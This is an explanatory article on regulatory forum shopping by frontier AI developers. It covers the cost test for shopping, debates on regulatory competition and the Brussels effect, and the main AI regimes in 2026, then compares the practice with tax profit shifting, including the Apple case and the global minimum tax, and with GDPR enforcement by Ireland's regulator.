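# Regulatory forum shopping by frontier AI developers

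## What regulatory forum shopping is, and the rules frontier AI developers face

Regulatory forum shopping is the practice of choosing the authority or set of rules likely to treat a business best when several could apply. A company that books its profits in a low-tax country may be doing it, and so may a drug maker that looks for the ethics board with the quickest approvals. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. EU law, US state laws and US export controls all bind these companies at once. Governments, standards bodies and the companies themselves have added voluntary tests, certificates and pledges. How much choice a developer has depends not just on the number of rules, but on what brings it under each one and whether it can easily change that.

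### From the courtroom to the regulator

The term "forum shopping" comes from litigation. When several courts could hear a case, the plaintiff's lawyer files in the one most likely to rule for the client. By 2022 one federal judge in Waco, Texas, was receiving almost a quarter of all US patent suits, because anyone who filed there knew which judge would get the case. The court then began assigning Waco's new patent cases at random among 12 judges.

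Lawyers mostly use "forum shopping" as a reproach. Juenger, in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International*, begins by admitting that the topic "has a bad name", but also cites a judge who called the practice "a national legal pastime". Bookman (2016) defends the practice in *The unsung virtues of global forum shopping*, arguing that a choice of courts across borders protects access to justice, helps private parties enforce regulation and pushes legal systems to reform. Defendants shop for forums as well as plaintiffs, and *Executive Branch Forum Shopping* points out that they can often influence where a challenge against them goes. A regulated company is in much the same position, because the way it arranges its affairs can influence who will judge it.

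According to *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, there were too few international bodies before the Second World War for the choice among them to matter, and the US government later brought the lawyers' practice into contests over international rules. Economists also use the term for choosing among private certifiers. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) study the owner of an idea or technical standard who tries to persuade users of its worth by choosing a more or less independent certifier.

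Regulatory forum shopping falls within the wider category of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies to what is in substance the same activity. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, traces the opportunity to a mismatch between a deal's economic substance and its legal classification. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, follows the legal scholar Annelise Riles in separating two kinds. Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences between places. For example, the file-sharing service Kazaa began in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, passed to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state without a copyright law. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences between legal labels within one place, as when the ride-hailing company Uber classified its drivers as something other than employees. Forum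 shopping is mostly jurisdictional, though a company may also choose between two bodies in the same country.

Regulatory competition is the government counterpart to forum shopping, in which lawmakers adjust their rules to attract or keep firms. It depends on firms being able to move, or at least on governments believing that firms can.

### Five choices open to an AI developer

A developer can choose where to have its seat and where to train its models, but this changes its legal position only if the rule in question depends on one of those locations. It can sometimes also choose its supervisor without leaving the market. In several fields, EU law gives a firm a lead authority, one national regulator that handles its cases on behalf of several countries, based on where the firm has its main European office. For general-purpose AI models, the EU ruled out this choice by giving supervision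 to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission.

Choosing a certifier or technical standard works differently because the developer needs the certifier's good reputation, and a certificate from a body that approves everything persuades nobody. In the working-paper version of *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole find that a sponsor with a free choice of certifier can let the certifier design the standard without being worse off. If few certifiers are available, the sponsor must concede more to users than it would like. In their model, regulation cannot improve on the private choice for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation makes society worse off for attractive ones.

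Voluntary frameworks give developers a fourth choice. A developer can sign a government's code, sign part of it, refuse, or write its own. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. According to the report, most such initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

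Finally, a developer can withhold a model from one country, release it there later, or use it only inside the company (internal deployment). A rule that applies to the sale of a product may not cover a model that the company does not sell.

### When shopping pays

Pollman quotes the tax scholar Victor Fleischer for the basic test: planning of this kind is "perfectly rational" so long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For an AI developer the test can take this form:

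ΔC + ΔD + ΔP > M + R

The left side is the yearly savings from the lighter regime, meaning a set of rules and the body that applies them. ΔC is the saving in compliance costs, ΔD is the saving from shorter delays, and ΔP is the fall in expected penalties (the chance of a fine times its size). On the right side, M is the cost of moving, spread over the years in which the firm benefits, and R is the lost revenue minus what it would have cost to earn.

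A hypothetical firm is based in country A, which has strict rules, while country B has light ones. Compliance costs $60 million a year under A's rules and $10 million under B's, and any firm that meets A's rules also meets B's. The firm releases each model everywhere on the same day, and delays from A's review cost it $80 million a year. B has no review. A's regulator has a 5 percent chance each year of imposing a $900 million fine, an expected penalty of $45 million a year, while B imposes no fines. Moving the company to B would cost $400 million, or $80 million a year over five years, and the disruption would lose it $30 million a year in business. The firm earns $1.2 billion a year after costs from its sales in A.

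Each country could regulate the firms based there, wherever they sell, or all firms that sell there, wherever they are based.

| $ million a year | Rule follows the seat, firm moves to B | Rule follows sales, firm moves to B | Rule follows sales, firm stops selling in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in compliance cost | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Saving in delay | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Saving in expected penalties | 45 | 0 | 45 |
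| Cost of moving | −80 | −80 | 0 |
| Revenue lost | −30 | −30 | −1,200 |
| Net result | +65 | −110 | −1,025 |

Under the seat rule the firm moves and gains $65 million a year. Under the sales rule the same move costs $110 million and saves nothing, because A's rules still apply to everything the firm sells in A. The only escape left is to give up A's customers, and that is ruinous here because A is a big market. Were sales there worth less than $175 million a year after costs, leaving would pay. A small country that writes strict rules with a sales trigger therefore stops firms from moving their seat to escape, but it may lose the product. (A trigger is the fact that brings a firm under a rule, such as its seat, a sale, or the amount of computing power it used in training.)

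The drawbacks of regulatory arbitrage are harder to add up in practice. Pollman asks why firms do not engage in it more often, given how many legal gaps exist. Part of the answer is that a firm that moves for one lenient rule also exchanges its old country's tax law, labour market and investors for the new country's. Arbitrage can also anger the public. Uber lost its London licence in 2017 after a series of scandals, including its use of software to evade enforcement officers elsewhere. It regained the licence on appeal in 2018, for a shorter term than usual and with new oversight. An AI developer that depends on governments as customers, or on scarce researchers who do not want to emigrate, would have a lot to lose from regulatory arbitrage.

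### Does competition between governments weaken rules or improve them?

The classic debate about regulatory forum shopping concerns US corporate law. Romano (2014) explains in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* that the state where a company incorporates supplies the law between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. A company can switch to another state's law with little more than paperwork. Most large US companies have chosen Delaware, which drew an average of 17 percent of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000.

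In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called the result a "race for the bottom". Managers choose the state where a company incorporates and prefer laws that are easy on them, so states that want the fees supply such laws. When one state loosens its code, others face pressure to do the same.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital market. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, the share prices of companies under that law will fall and the companies will pay more for capital. In time, a creditor or a hostile bidder will remove the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose the law that investors prefer, and states will compete to write it. Romano judges that the data support Winter, since competition has tended to produce codes in line with what investors want. This reasoning rests on an older argument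 by the economist Charles Tiebout, who wrote in 1956 that local governments compete for residents by offering different packages of public services, and people can settle where the package suits them. Competition also gives governments a reason to experiment.

Cary and Winter agreed that firms can change their state of incorporation at little cost and that states compete for them. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar disputed the second point in 2002, arguing that states other than Delaware hardly try, since their officials show little interest in attracting incorporations. Romano answers that these states compete defensively, by revising their codes to keep local firms from leaving. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware faces more pressure from the federal government than from other states, because the federal government takes over an issue, or threatens to, once it becomes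 big enough. His account applies easily to AI, since US states legislate on it under the threat of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

Winter's argument carries over to AI less well. Romano's defence of state competition depends on the claim that corporate law has no significant spillovers, because managers and shareholders bear its costs and enjoy its benefits. She accepts that the optimistic result fails where a state can push costs onto outsiders. Air pollution is a standard example of a race to the bottom for the same reason. Safety rules for frontier AI deal largely with harm to outsiders. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, both the attacker and the patients may live far from the state that regulated the developer. Investors will value a company less for such harm only to the extent that they expect it to lose money through liability,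 regulation or lost customers. Even by the optimists' reasoning, therefore, Cary's worry is stronger for AI than it was for corporate charters.

The argument that multiple regimes allow experimentation is stronger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but leave people exposed to harm if they wait. Regimes that impose different duties can produce evidence that a single regime could not, provided somebody compares the results and developers do not all move to the weakest regime.

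### The Brussels effect

Rules can also become stricter as they spread between jurisdictions. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) coined that term for the EU's power to set standards for firms and governments elsewhere without a treaty. She distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules for their products worldwide because one version is cheaper than several. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply urge them to.

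In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford sets out five conditions, all of which must hold:

- The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that firms cannot afford to leave it.
- It has regulators with the skill and powers to make rules count.
- It has the political will to write strict rules.
- The rules aim at something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are; capital does not.
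- Firms cannot profitably divide their production, for legal, technical or economic reasons, into a strict version for one market and a lax version for the rest.

Like the sales trigger in the invented example, the first and fourth conditions keep the firm in the market and under the rule. The fifth determines whether people elsewhere benefit, because a firm that stays in country A can still save money by selling a compliant product there and a cheaper one in country B.

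Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expected parts of it to have a de facto effect, most likely for products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and thought it might also have one for developers of general-purpose models. The effect depended largely on what they call "early forking". If compliance means changing a basic feature early in development, a firm that wants two versions must maintain two lines of technology, and may prefer to sell the compliant version everywhere.

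Whether frontier AI developers follow an EU rule worldwide probably depends on what the rule covers. Training a large model twice to meet two sets of laws would be very expensive, so developers should tend to apply duties that affect training or the assessment of a model's dangers everywhere. Release dates, labels and individual features are easy to vary by country, so developers can follow EU rules on these only in the EU.

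There is now some evidence that the EU AI Act's influence is spreading. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports research finding that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. But companies can cite a law without obeying it, and the figure covers companies in general, few of which train frontier models. The Brussels effect could also weaken. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that EU law-makers would be to blame, because they rely too heavily on the effect and too little on good regulatory practice.

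### The regimes in December 2026

The table lists the main regulatory regimes that frontier developers face. Thresholds in "operations" refer to the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Regime | Binding or voluntary | Trigger | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Placing a model on the EU market; extra duties for the most capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office |
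| EU Code of Practice, a way to show compliance with the Act | Voluntary | Signature | AI Office, through its supervision under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Size thresholds close to California's, and a link to New York | State attorney general |
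| US export controls | Binding | Export of listed chips and related technology | US Commerce Department |
| Testing by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | Agreement with the developer | Nobody; CAISI only tests |
| Testing by UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Developer shares a model | Nobody; UK AISI only tests |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Binding | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
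| Private standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Voluntary | Application for a certificate | Private certifiers |
| Companies' own safety frameworks and pledges | Voluntary, unless a law requires a framework | Publication or signature | The company itself |

Most of the binding regimes apply at the same time, so a developer cannot forum shop by choosing one over another. A developer that sells in Paris and Los Angeles owes duties to both the AI Office and California. Satisfying one does not release it from the other unless the second regime grants recognition, meaning it accepts compliance with the first as enough.

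The triggers also differ in how easily a developer can change them. The EU and Chinese rules apply to developers that serve those markets, so moving the head office would not remove them. Export controls apply to the chips themselves. A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but a state still needs some link to the developer to enforce that law, and a developer might try to cut that link. In the voluntary rows, M is close to zero because a company can decline to sign or to share a model without moving any employees. It risks only the reaction of regulators, customers and the public.

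### Four questions for every case

Warnings about shopping by AI developers are easier to find than cases. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala writes that developers who find one country's audits too burdensome "might move development to jurisdictions with fewer regulatory restrictions". The article names no developer that has done so. Four questions help to keep a possibility apart from an event:

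1. Was there a choice, in the sense that the firm could lawfully have come under a different regime or judge?
2. Did the options differ in strictness?
3. Did the firm take the more lenient option, or threaten to?
4. Is there evidence that leniency was the reason?

For Kazaa, the answer to the first three questions is clearly yes. Its owners could sell to a company in another country, Vanuatu had no copyright law while the Netherlands did, and the sale went ahead. The sale came soon after litigation, which is strong circumstantial evidence for a yes on the fourth. Delaware is a harder case, even though thousands of companies have plainly chosen it. Cary and Winter disagreed over whether its law is lenient at all, so the second question remains open. A company may also choose Delaware because its court has long experience of corporate disputes.

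A firm that answers yes only to the first question has made an ordinary, lawful business choice. A firm that says it will leave and then stays has made a threat, which may still change the law if legislators believe it. Proving forum shopping requires a yes to all four questions, and the fourth is usually the hardest to establish. Companies seldom write down that they moved to escape a regulator, and the country with lighter rules may also have cheaper electricity, which could explain the move.

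## Tax: shifting profits and the global minimum tax

Tax is the best-documented field of regulatory forum shopping, partly because shopping costs so little there. A multinational can shift its profits to a lighter tax regime without moving a factory or giving up a customer. In the cost test set out earlier, M is only the fees of lawyers and accountants and R is close to zero, so even a modest difference in tax rates is worth exploiting.

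*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes three ways a corporate group can shift profits to a low-tax country. Companies in the group can trade with each other at prices that leave the profit there. A subsidiary there can lend to the others at high interest. Or the group can transfer intangible property, such as patents, trademarks or algorithms, to that subsidiary and have the other companies pay royalties to use it. Royalties are especially hard to police because tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but an algorithm that only one group uses has no market price.

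Suppose a large software group makes a €120 million profit in a country with a 25 percent tax rate, and pays €30 million in tax. It then transfers its software rights to a subsidiary in a tax haven with a 5 percent rate, and the operating company pays that subsidiary €100 million a year in royalties. Royalties count as a cost, so the operating company's profit falls to €20 million and its tax to €5 million. The haven subsidiary pays another €5 million. The group's total tax falls from €30 million to €10 million, although the same people still write and sell the same software in the same places.

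### The double Irish and the Apple case

The best-known version was the "double Irish", which many US technology and drug companies used. It worked roughly like this:

1. A US parent transferred the right to use its technology outside the United States to company A, which it registered in Ireland but ran from Bermuda, a territory that had no corporate income tax until 2025.
2. Irish law treated a company like A as resident in the place where its managers ran it, while US law looked at where it was registered. For Irish tax purposes A was therefore Bermudian, and for US purposes it was Irish.
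3. A licensed the technology to company B, also Irish, which had real offices and staff and sold to customers across Europe.
4. B paid A royalties that used up most of its profit, and paid Ireland's 12.5 percent rate on what was left.
5. The parent elected to have the US authorities treat A and B as a single company. The royalty then disappeared from view, and so did the US tax that would otherwise have fallen on it as passive income.

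Many groups sent the royalty through a Dutch company to avoid an Irish tax on payments made directly to Bermuda. Such detours are visible in the aggregate data. Tørsløv and colleagues found that most profit leaving the EU's high-tax countries goes first to a haven inside the EU, but about half of all the profit that leaves ends up in havens outside the EU. Ireland closed the double Irish to new companies in 2015 and let existing users continue until the end of 2020.

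Apple used the same gap in the residence rules with a simpler structure. Two of its companies, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe, were registered and had branches in Ireland but were not tax resident there. They held the licences to Apple's intellectual property for sales outside the United States. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-465/20 P* (2024), Ireland issued tax rulings in 1991 and 2007 that approved a method of calculating the companies' Irish profits that excluded profits from the licences. The exclusion was essentially on the ground that the companies' head offices were elsewhere and Apple managed the licences from the United States. The European Commission had found that these head offices had no employees or premises. Mobile World Live reported that Apple's tax rate under the rulings fell as low as 0.005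 percent in 2014.

In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful state aid, meaning an advantage that a government gives to particular firms, and put the benefit at €13 billion. Ireland and Apple both sued, and in 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the decision for lack of proof. On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that judgment and gave a final ruling for the Commission. The outcome depended on what the Irish branches were compared with. The General Court had given weight to the work Apple did in California. The Court of Justice held that Irish law required comparing the branches with the two companies' own head offices, and on that comparison the licence profits belonged to the branches. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) puts the sum that Ireland had to recover at €14.3 billion.

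Ireland had fought for eight years against receiving this money, presumably because it valued its reputation with other multinationals more. Apple's case comes close to a yes on all four questions. Apple had a choice, the options differed enormously, and it took the lenient one. The court did not have to settle Apple's motive, since state aid law concerns what the government gave. But while Apple had ordinary business reasons to employ people in Ireland, it is hard to think of one for assigning most of the profit to a head office without staff.

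### How much profit moves

One company's arrangements are little evidence of how common profit shifting is. Tørsløv and colleagues measured it worldwide by comparing the ratio of pre-tax profits to wages at foreign-owned and local firms within each haven. Local firms in havens typically made 30 to 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland made $8.

If π_f is the ratio for foreign-owned firms, π_l the ratio for local firms and W_f the wages that foreign-owned firms pay, the estimate for a haven is:

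Shifted profit = (π_f − π_l) × W_f

Local firms in Ireland make about $0.5 billion of profit for each $1 billion of wages. This implies that, for each $1 billion of wages foreign-owned firms pay there, about $7.5 billion of their reported profit comes from elsewhere. Across all havens, shifted profits came to an estimated $616 billion in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries. US firms shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and other firms shifted about a quarter.

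The method assumes that foreign-owned firms would be no more profitable than local ones if tax played no part. Several checks support this assumption, though it appears to favor a high estimate, since Apple would surely earn more per employee than an Irish builder anywhere. Outside the havens, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones. Within them, differences in machinery and other capital explain at most a tenth of the profitability gap. Research doesn't explain it either, because havens had only 8 percent of the research staff of US firms' foreign affiliates in 2014. A second estimate of total shifted profits, based on unusually large payments of royalties, fees and interest into havens, came to $649 billion.

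The main dispute concerns double counting. If a Dutch holding company owns a Bermudian subsidiary that earns $10 million, the statistics may record the profit in Bermuda and again in the Netherlands as the holding company's investment income. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argued that researchers had misread US data in this way and overstated profit shifting. Published estimates of the yearly revenue loss ran from $80 billion to $280 billion, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*. Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, also finds in *Trends in Base Erosion and Profit Shifting* that much less income appears in havens when it is traced to its original source.

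*Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies?* (Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman, 2026) removed the duplicated income from several US sources and still found about half of US firms' foreign profits in havens. Zucman also co-wrote the disputed estimates, so this is a reply rather than an independent check. But the criticism applies mostly to studies built from US data. The 36 percent figure comes from national accounts and from statistics that havens and other countries collect about foreign-owned firms, which should count each profit once. The exact share is uncertain, but a gap of $8 to 50 cents is too wide for this kind of accounting error to explain.

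### The 15 percent minimum

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. They negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax policy, and the first countries applied it in 2024. Each country can still set its own rate, but if a group is taxed below 15 percent in one country, other countries can collect the difference.

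For each country where a group operates, the group divides the tax it pays there by its profit there. If the result, t, is below 15 percent, it owes a top-up. The rules first exclude an amount linked to its payroll and physical assets in that country, as a rough allowance for real activity. With profit P and exclusion E:

Top-up = (15% − t) × (P − E)

The haven subsidiary in the earlier example has €100 million of profit and pays 5 percent tax. Suppose its staff and buildings entitle it to exclude €20 million of that profit. The 10 percent top-up then applies to the remaining €80 million, so the group owes another €8 million.

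The haven has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't collect, the parent company's country may do so under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect under the "undertaxed profits rule". The company therefore saves nothing if the haven declines to collect the €8 million.

| € million | Tax in the operating country | Tax in the haven | Top-up | Total |
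|---|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Royalty, before the minimum tax | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Royalty, minimum tax, €20m excluded | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Royalty, minimum tax, nothing excluded | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Shifting profit still saves the group money in every row. The saving falls from €20 million to €12 million, or to €10 million if the subsidiary exists only on paper. The exclusion also gives the group a new reason to move real staff and equipment to the haven, since having them there exempts part of its profit from the top-up.

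More than 60 countries and territories had implemented the rules by July 2026, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. The United States has not, and it has obtained an exception for its companies. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exclude groups with a US parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the ground that US law already taxes their profits robustly. On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax forum adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement for financial years from the start of 2026, and so far only the United States qualifies.

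The exception doesn't cover the havens' own top-up taxes, which Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expect to become the main way of enforcing the minimum. If the haven in the example has such a tax, a US group and a French group both owe the €8 million. If it doesn't, France can collect the €8 million from the French group, but the US group is subject only to the US minimum tax on foreign income. That tax pools income from different countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can offset low ones in a haven. A haven could therefore try to attract US groups by repealing its top-up tax. According to City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, this was one way the system might have unravelled, but it hasn't happened so far.

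Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, thinks the whole global minimum tax framework was probably unnecessary. The largest tax increases came at companies whose home country applied an income inclusion rule, and any country could have passed such a law alone, as the United States did in 2017. But a company can escape a home-country tax by changing its home country. The undertaxed profits rule is meant to make such a move pointless, and it works only if many countries apply it.

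### Has shifting fallen?

The share of foreign profits shifted to tax havens had begun to fall before the minimum tax started. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, extends the earlier method and estimates that the share was 4 percent in 1975 and 34 percent in 2023. It peaked in 2017, just before a US reform cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and added measures against profit shifting. An earlier series by Wier and Zucman, which ended in 2019, had shown no change after 2015.

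US companies account for the entire decline since 2018. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues found that six large US companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook, cut the foreign share of their profits by more than 20 percentage points after moving intellectual property back to the United States. But US firms as a group still booked about 50 percent of their foreign profits in havens until 2020.

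There is less evidence from after 2024. The OECD's *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, published in July 2026, compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points for the groups above the threshold, with no detectable fall in investment or jobs, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Extra revenue in 2024 was between €79 billion and €109 billion, well below the OECD's earlier forecasts. The study did not measure profit shifting itself, and groups near the threshold are a poor guide to how a company as large as Apple would respond. OECD officials also estimated that the tax will reduce shifting by between 22.6 and 44.6 percent, but that range comes from a model.

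Other evidence on profit shifting is mixed. The OECD's 2025 statistics suggested modest reductions. But the next edition pointed to a slight increase in the mismatch between where companies report profits and where they do business, according to KPMG's *OECD Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). The FACT Coalition, a campaign group, found that forty US corporations saved more than $11.5 billion through tax havens in 2025, according to Leddy's *Disclosures Show US Corporations Cut Tax Bills by Billions Last Year*.

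The tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect windfalls from the new tax, according to press reports collected in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Guernsey's treasury lead said in those reports that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving the island because of the tax. This would be expected if the top-up works, since leaving saves little when the next country also charges 15 percent. It also means that plenty of profit is still in Guernsey. An Oxford tax specialist quoted in the same reports thought companies would wait to see how the rules settle before reorganising.

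### What carries over to AI

A frontier developer could use these structures to reduce its own taxes. Its most valuable asset is a set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and a group can assign the rights to them to a subsidiary in a haven as easily as it once assigned a search algorithm. The transfer would not exempt the developer from the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, because neither depends on where the owner of the weights is registered. It also would not move the chips, electricity and specialist staff needed to train a model.

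The tax record does not establish that AI developers will stay where they are. Research staff remained in high-tax countries while the profits from their work went elsewhere, but the companies got the low rate without moving anyone. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show whether they would have moved people if that had been the only way to get it.

Tax offers a firmer lesson about what triggers a rule. Multinationals often changed their tax regime when they could do so on paper, and they shifted a third of their foreign profits this way. Companies could avoid an AI rule in the same way if it depended on a registered office or on which subsidiary signs the contract, and Ireland's role in data protection rests partly on such a choice. The US exception matters for AI because many frontier developers are American. It shows that a powerful government can get its own companies excused from a common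 rule without their having to move. A top-up rule would also be harder to apply to AI, because a second country can collect €8 million of missing tax far more easily than it can make up for a missing safety test.

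## Data protection: why so many firms answer to Ireland

A US technology company that put its European headquarters in Dublin for the low taxes also came under the Irish privacy regulator. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, so a company can't avoid it by moving to Ireland. But the location of a company's European headquarters decides which national authority investigates it and proposes the penalty, so a company can choose its regulator by choosing where to put that headquarters.

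### How the one-stop shop works

Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) enforces the GDPR through its own data protection authority, so a company with users everywhere could in principle face 30 investigations of the same conduct. The "one-stop shop" is meant to prevent this. If a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority where it has its main establishment becomes its lead authority. That is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if a different EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts instead.

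A nominal office in Dublin should not be enough to qualify a company for the one-stop shop. Zallone (2026), in *L’Europa val bene una birra*, summarises a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. If managers outside the EU make the decisions, the company has no main establishment in the EU and cannot use the one-stop shop. The burden of proof is on the company. Read strictly, this test would exclude a company whose Californian managers make all the real decisions about data.

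The other authorities keep some powers of their own. Each can deal with cases that affect only people in its own country, take urgent measures for up to three months, or act if the lead authority declines a case. Otherwise they have to work through a common procedure:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends the other authorities concerned a draft decision.
2. They have four weeks to object, with reasons.
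3. The lead authority revises its draft or refers the dispute to the Board.
4. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority within a month, which it can extend by another month. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, and must follow the Board's ruling.

Most of the lead authority's influence comes from the investigation. The other authorities can object to a weak draft decision, but only once the lead authority has produced one.

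### WhatsApp: from €50 million to €225 million

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, went through all five steps. According to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* (2026), the Irish regulator began to investigate in late 2018 whether WhatsApp properly informed people about its use of their data. Two years later it circulated a draft proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected. Ireland could not reach agreement with them and referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021.

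On 28 July 2021 the Board ordered Ireland to find additional violations and impose a much higher fine, as PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* recounts. Ireland had based its figure on the most serious breach alone, while the Board held that every breach should count and that the amount should reflect the revenue of the whole Facebook group. In its final decision in August, Ireland fined WhatsApp a total of €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range. This included €90 million for violating the general principle of transparency, a breach the Board had added, and €75 million for failing to inform non-users whose phone numbers WhatsApp had collected from users' contacts. The other two fines, of €30 million each, were for WhatsApp's failings toward users.

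WhatsApp then challenged the Board's decision at the EU's General Court, which refused in December 2022 to hear the case. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that refusal and sent the case back for a ruling on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR. WhatsApp called the Board an "unelected authority" and welcomed the chance to hold it accountable, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). If WhatsApp had hoped that answering to Ireland would bring a mild penalty, the Board prevented that. WhatsApp still gained time, since the fine remained in dispute more than seven years after the inquiry began.

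### Is Ireland lenient?

Critics accuse the Irish regulator of being soft and slow. Eight of the nine disputes that the Board settled between 2020 and 2023 concerned Irish draft decisions. In one of them, Ireland had proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but the dispute led to a €1.2 billion fine in 2023, the largest under the GDPR so far. Ireland would account for many of the disputes anyway, because it is the lead regulator for most of the big US technology companies, but its drafts in these cases tended to be milder than its peers wanted.

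The inquiries have also taken years. One into LinkedIn followed a complaint from 2018 and ended in October 2024, and one into TikTok ran from September 2021 to May 2025. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes a complaint made on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, about Meta's handling of sensitive data. In January 2025 the General Court ruled that Ireland had to investigate it. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it has imposed on major companies. Noyb also objected when Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as its third data protection commissioner in 2025.

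Ireland's defenders can reply that no other authority has imposed such large fines. Its fines have totalled €4.04 billion since May 2018, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. For 2024, the regulator reported 11 inquiry decisions and €652 million in fines, according to *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (Dissent, 2025). Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that in 2025 Ireland issued four fines worth nearly €531 million, while France issued 84 worth €486 million. TikTok's fine for sending data to China made up €530 million of the Irish figure.

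The Data Protection Commission also has a heavy workload. Its *Annual Report 2025* records 16,160 new cases, 45 percent more than the year before, and 11,734 concluded ones. Only 208 of the concluded cases were cross-border complaints, and the regulator finished just four large inquiries. It had 295 staff at the end of the year, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

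Neither the total of fines nor the collection rate is a good measure of leniency. GDPR fines rise with revenue, so an authority that supervises Meta and TikTok will impose large ones even if it is only moderately strict, and the Board forced up several of Ireland's largest. The collection rate is 0.6 percent mostly because Ireland cannot collect a fine while a company is appealing against it. The Data Protection Commission reported a rise in company lawsuits over its cross-border inquiries in 2025. Litigation has also led the regulator to reconsider a ban on TikTok's data transfers, according to the Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

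How other authorities respond to Ireland's draft decisions is more informative. They raised no objections to the LinkedIn and TikTok drafts, which led to fines of €310 million and €530 million. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold assert that technology companies "successfully captured" the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, but they give no figures, and these two fines are hard to reconcile with such a strong claim. At least since 2023, the evidence that the regulator is slow has been stronger than the evidence that it is lenient.

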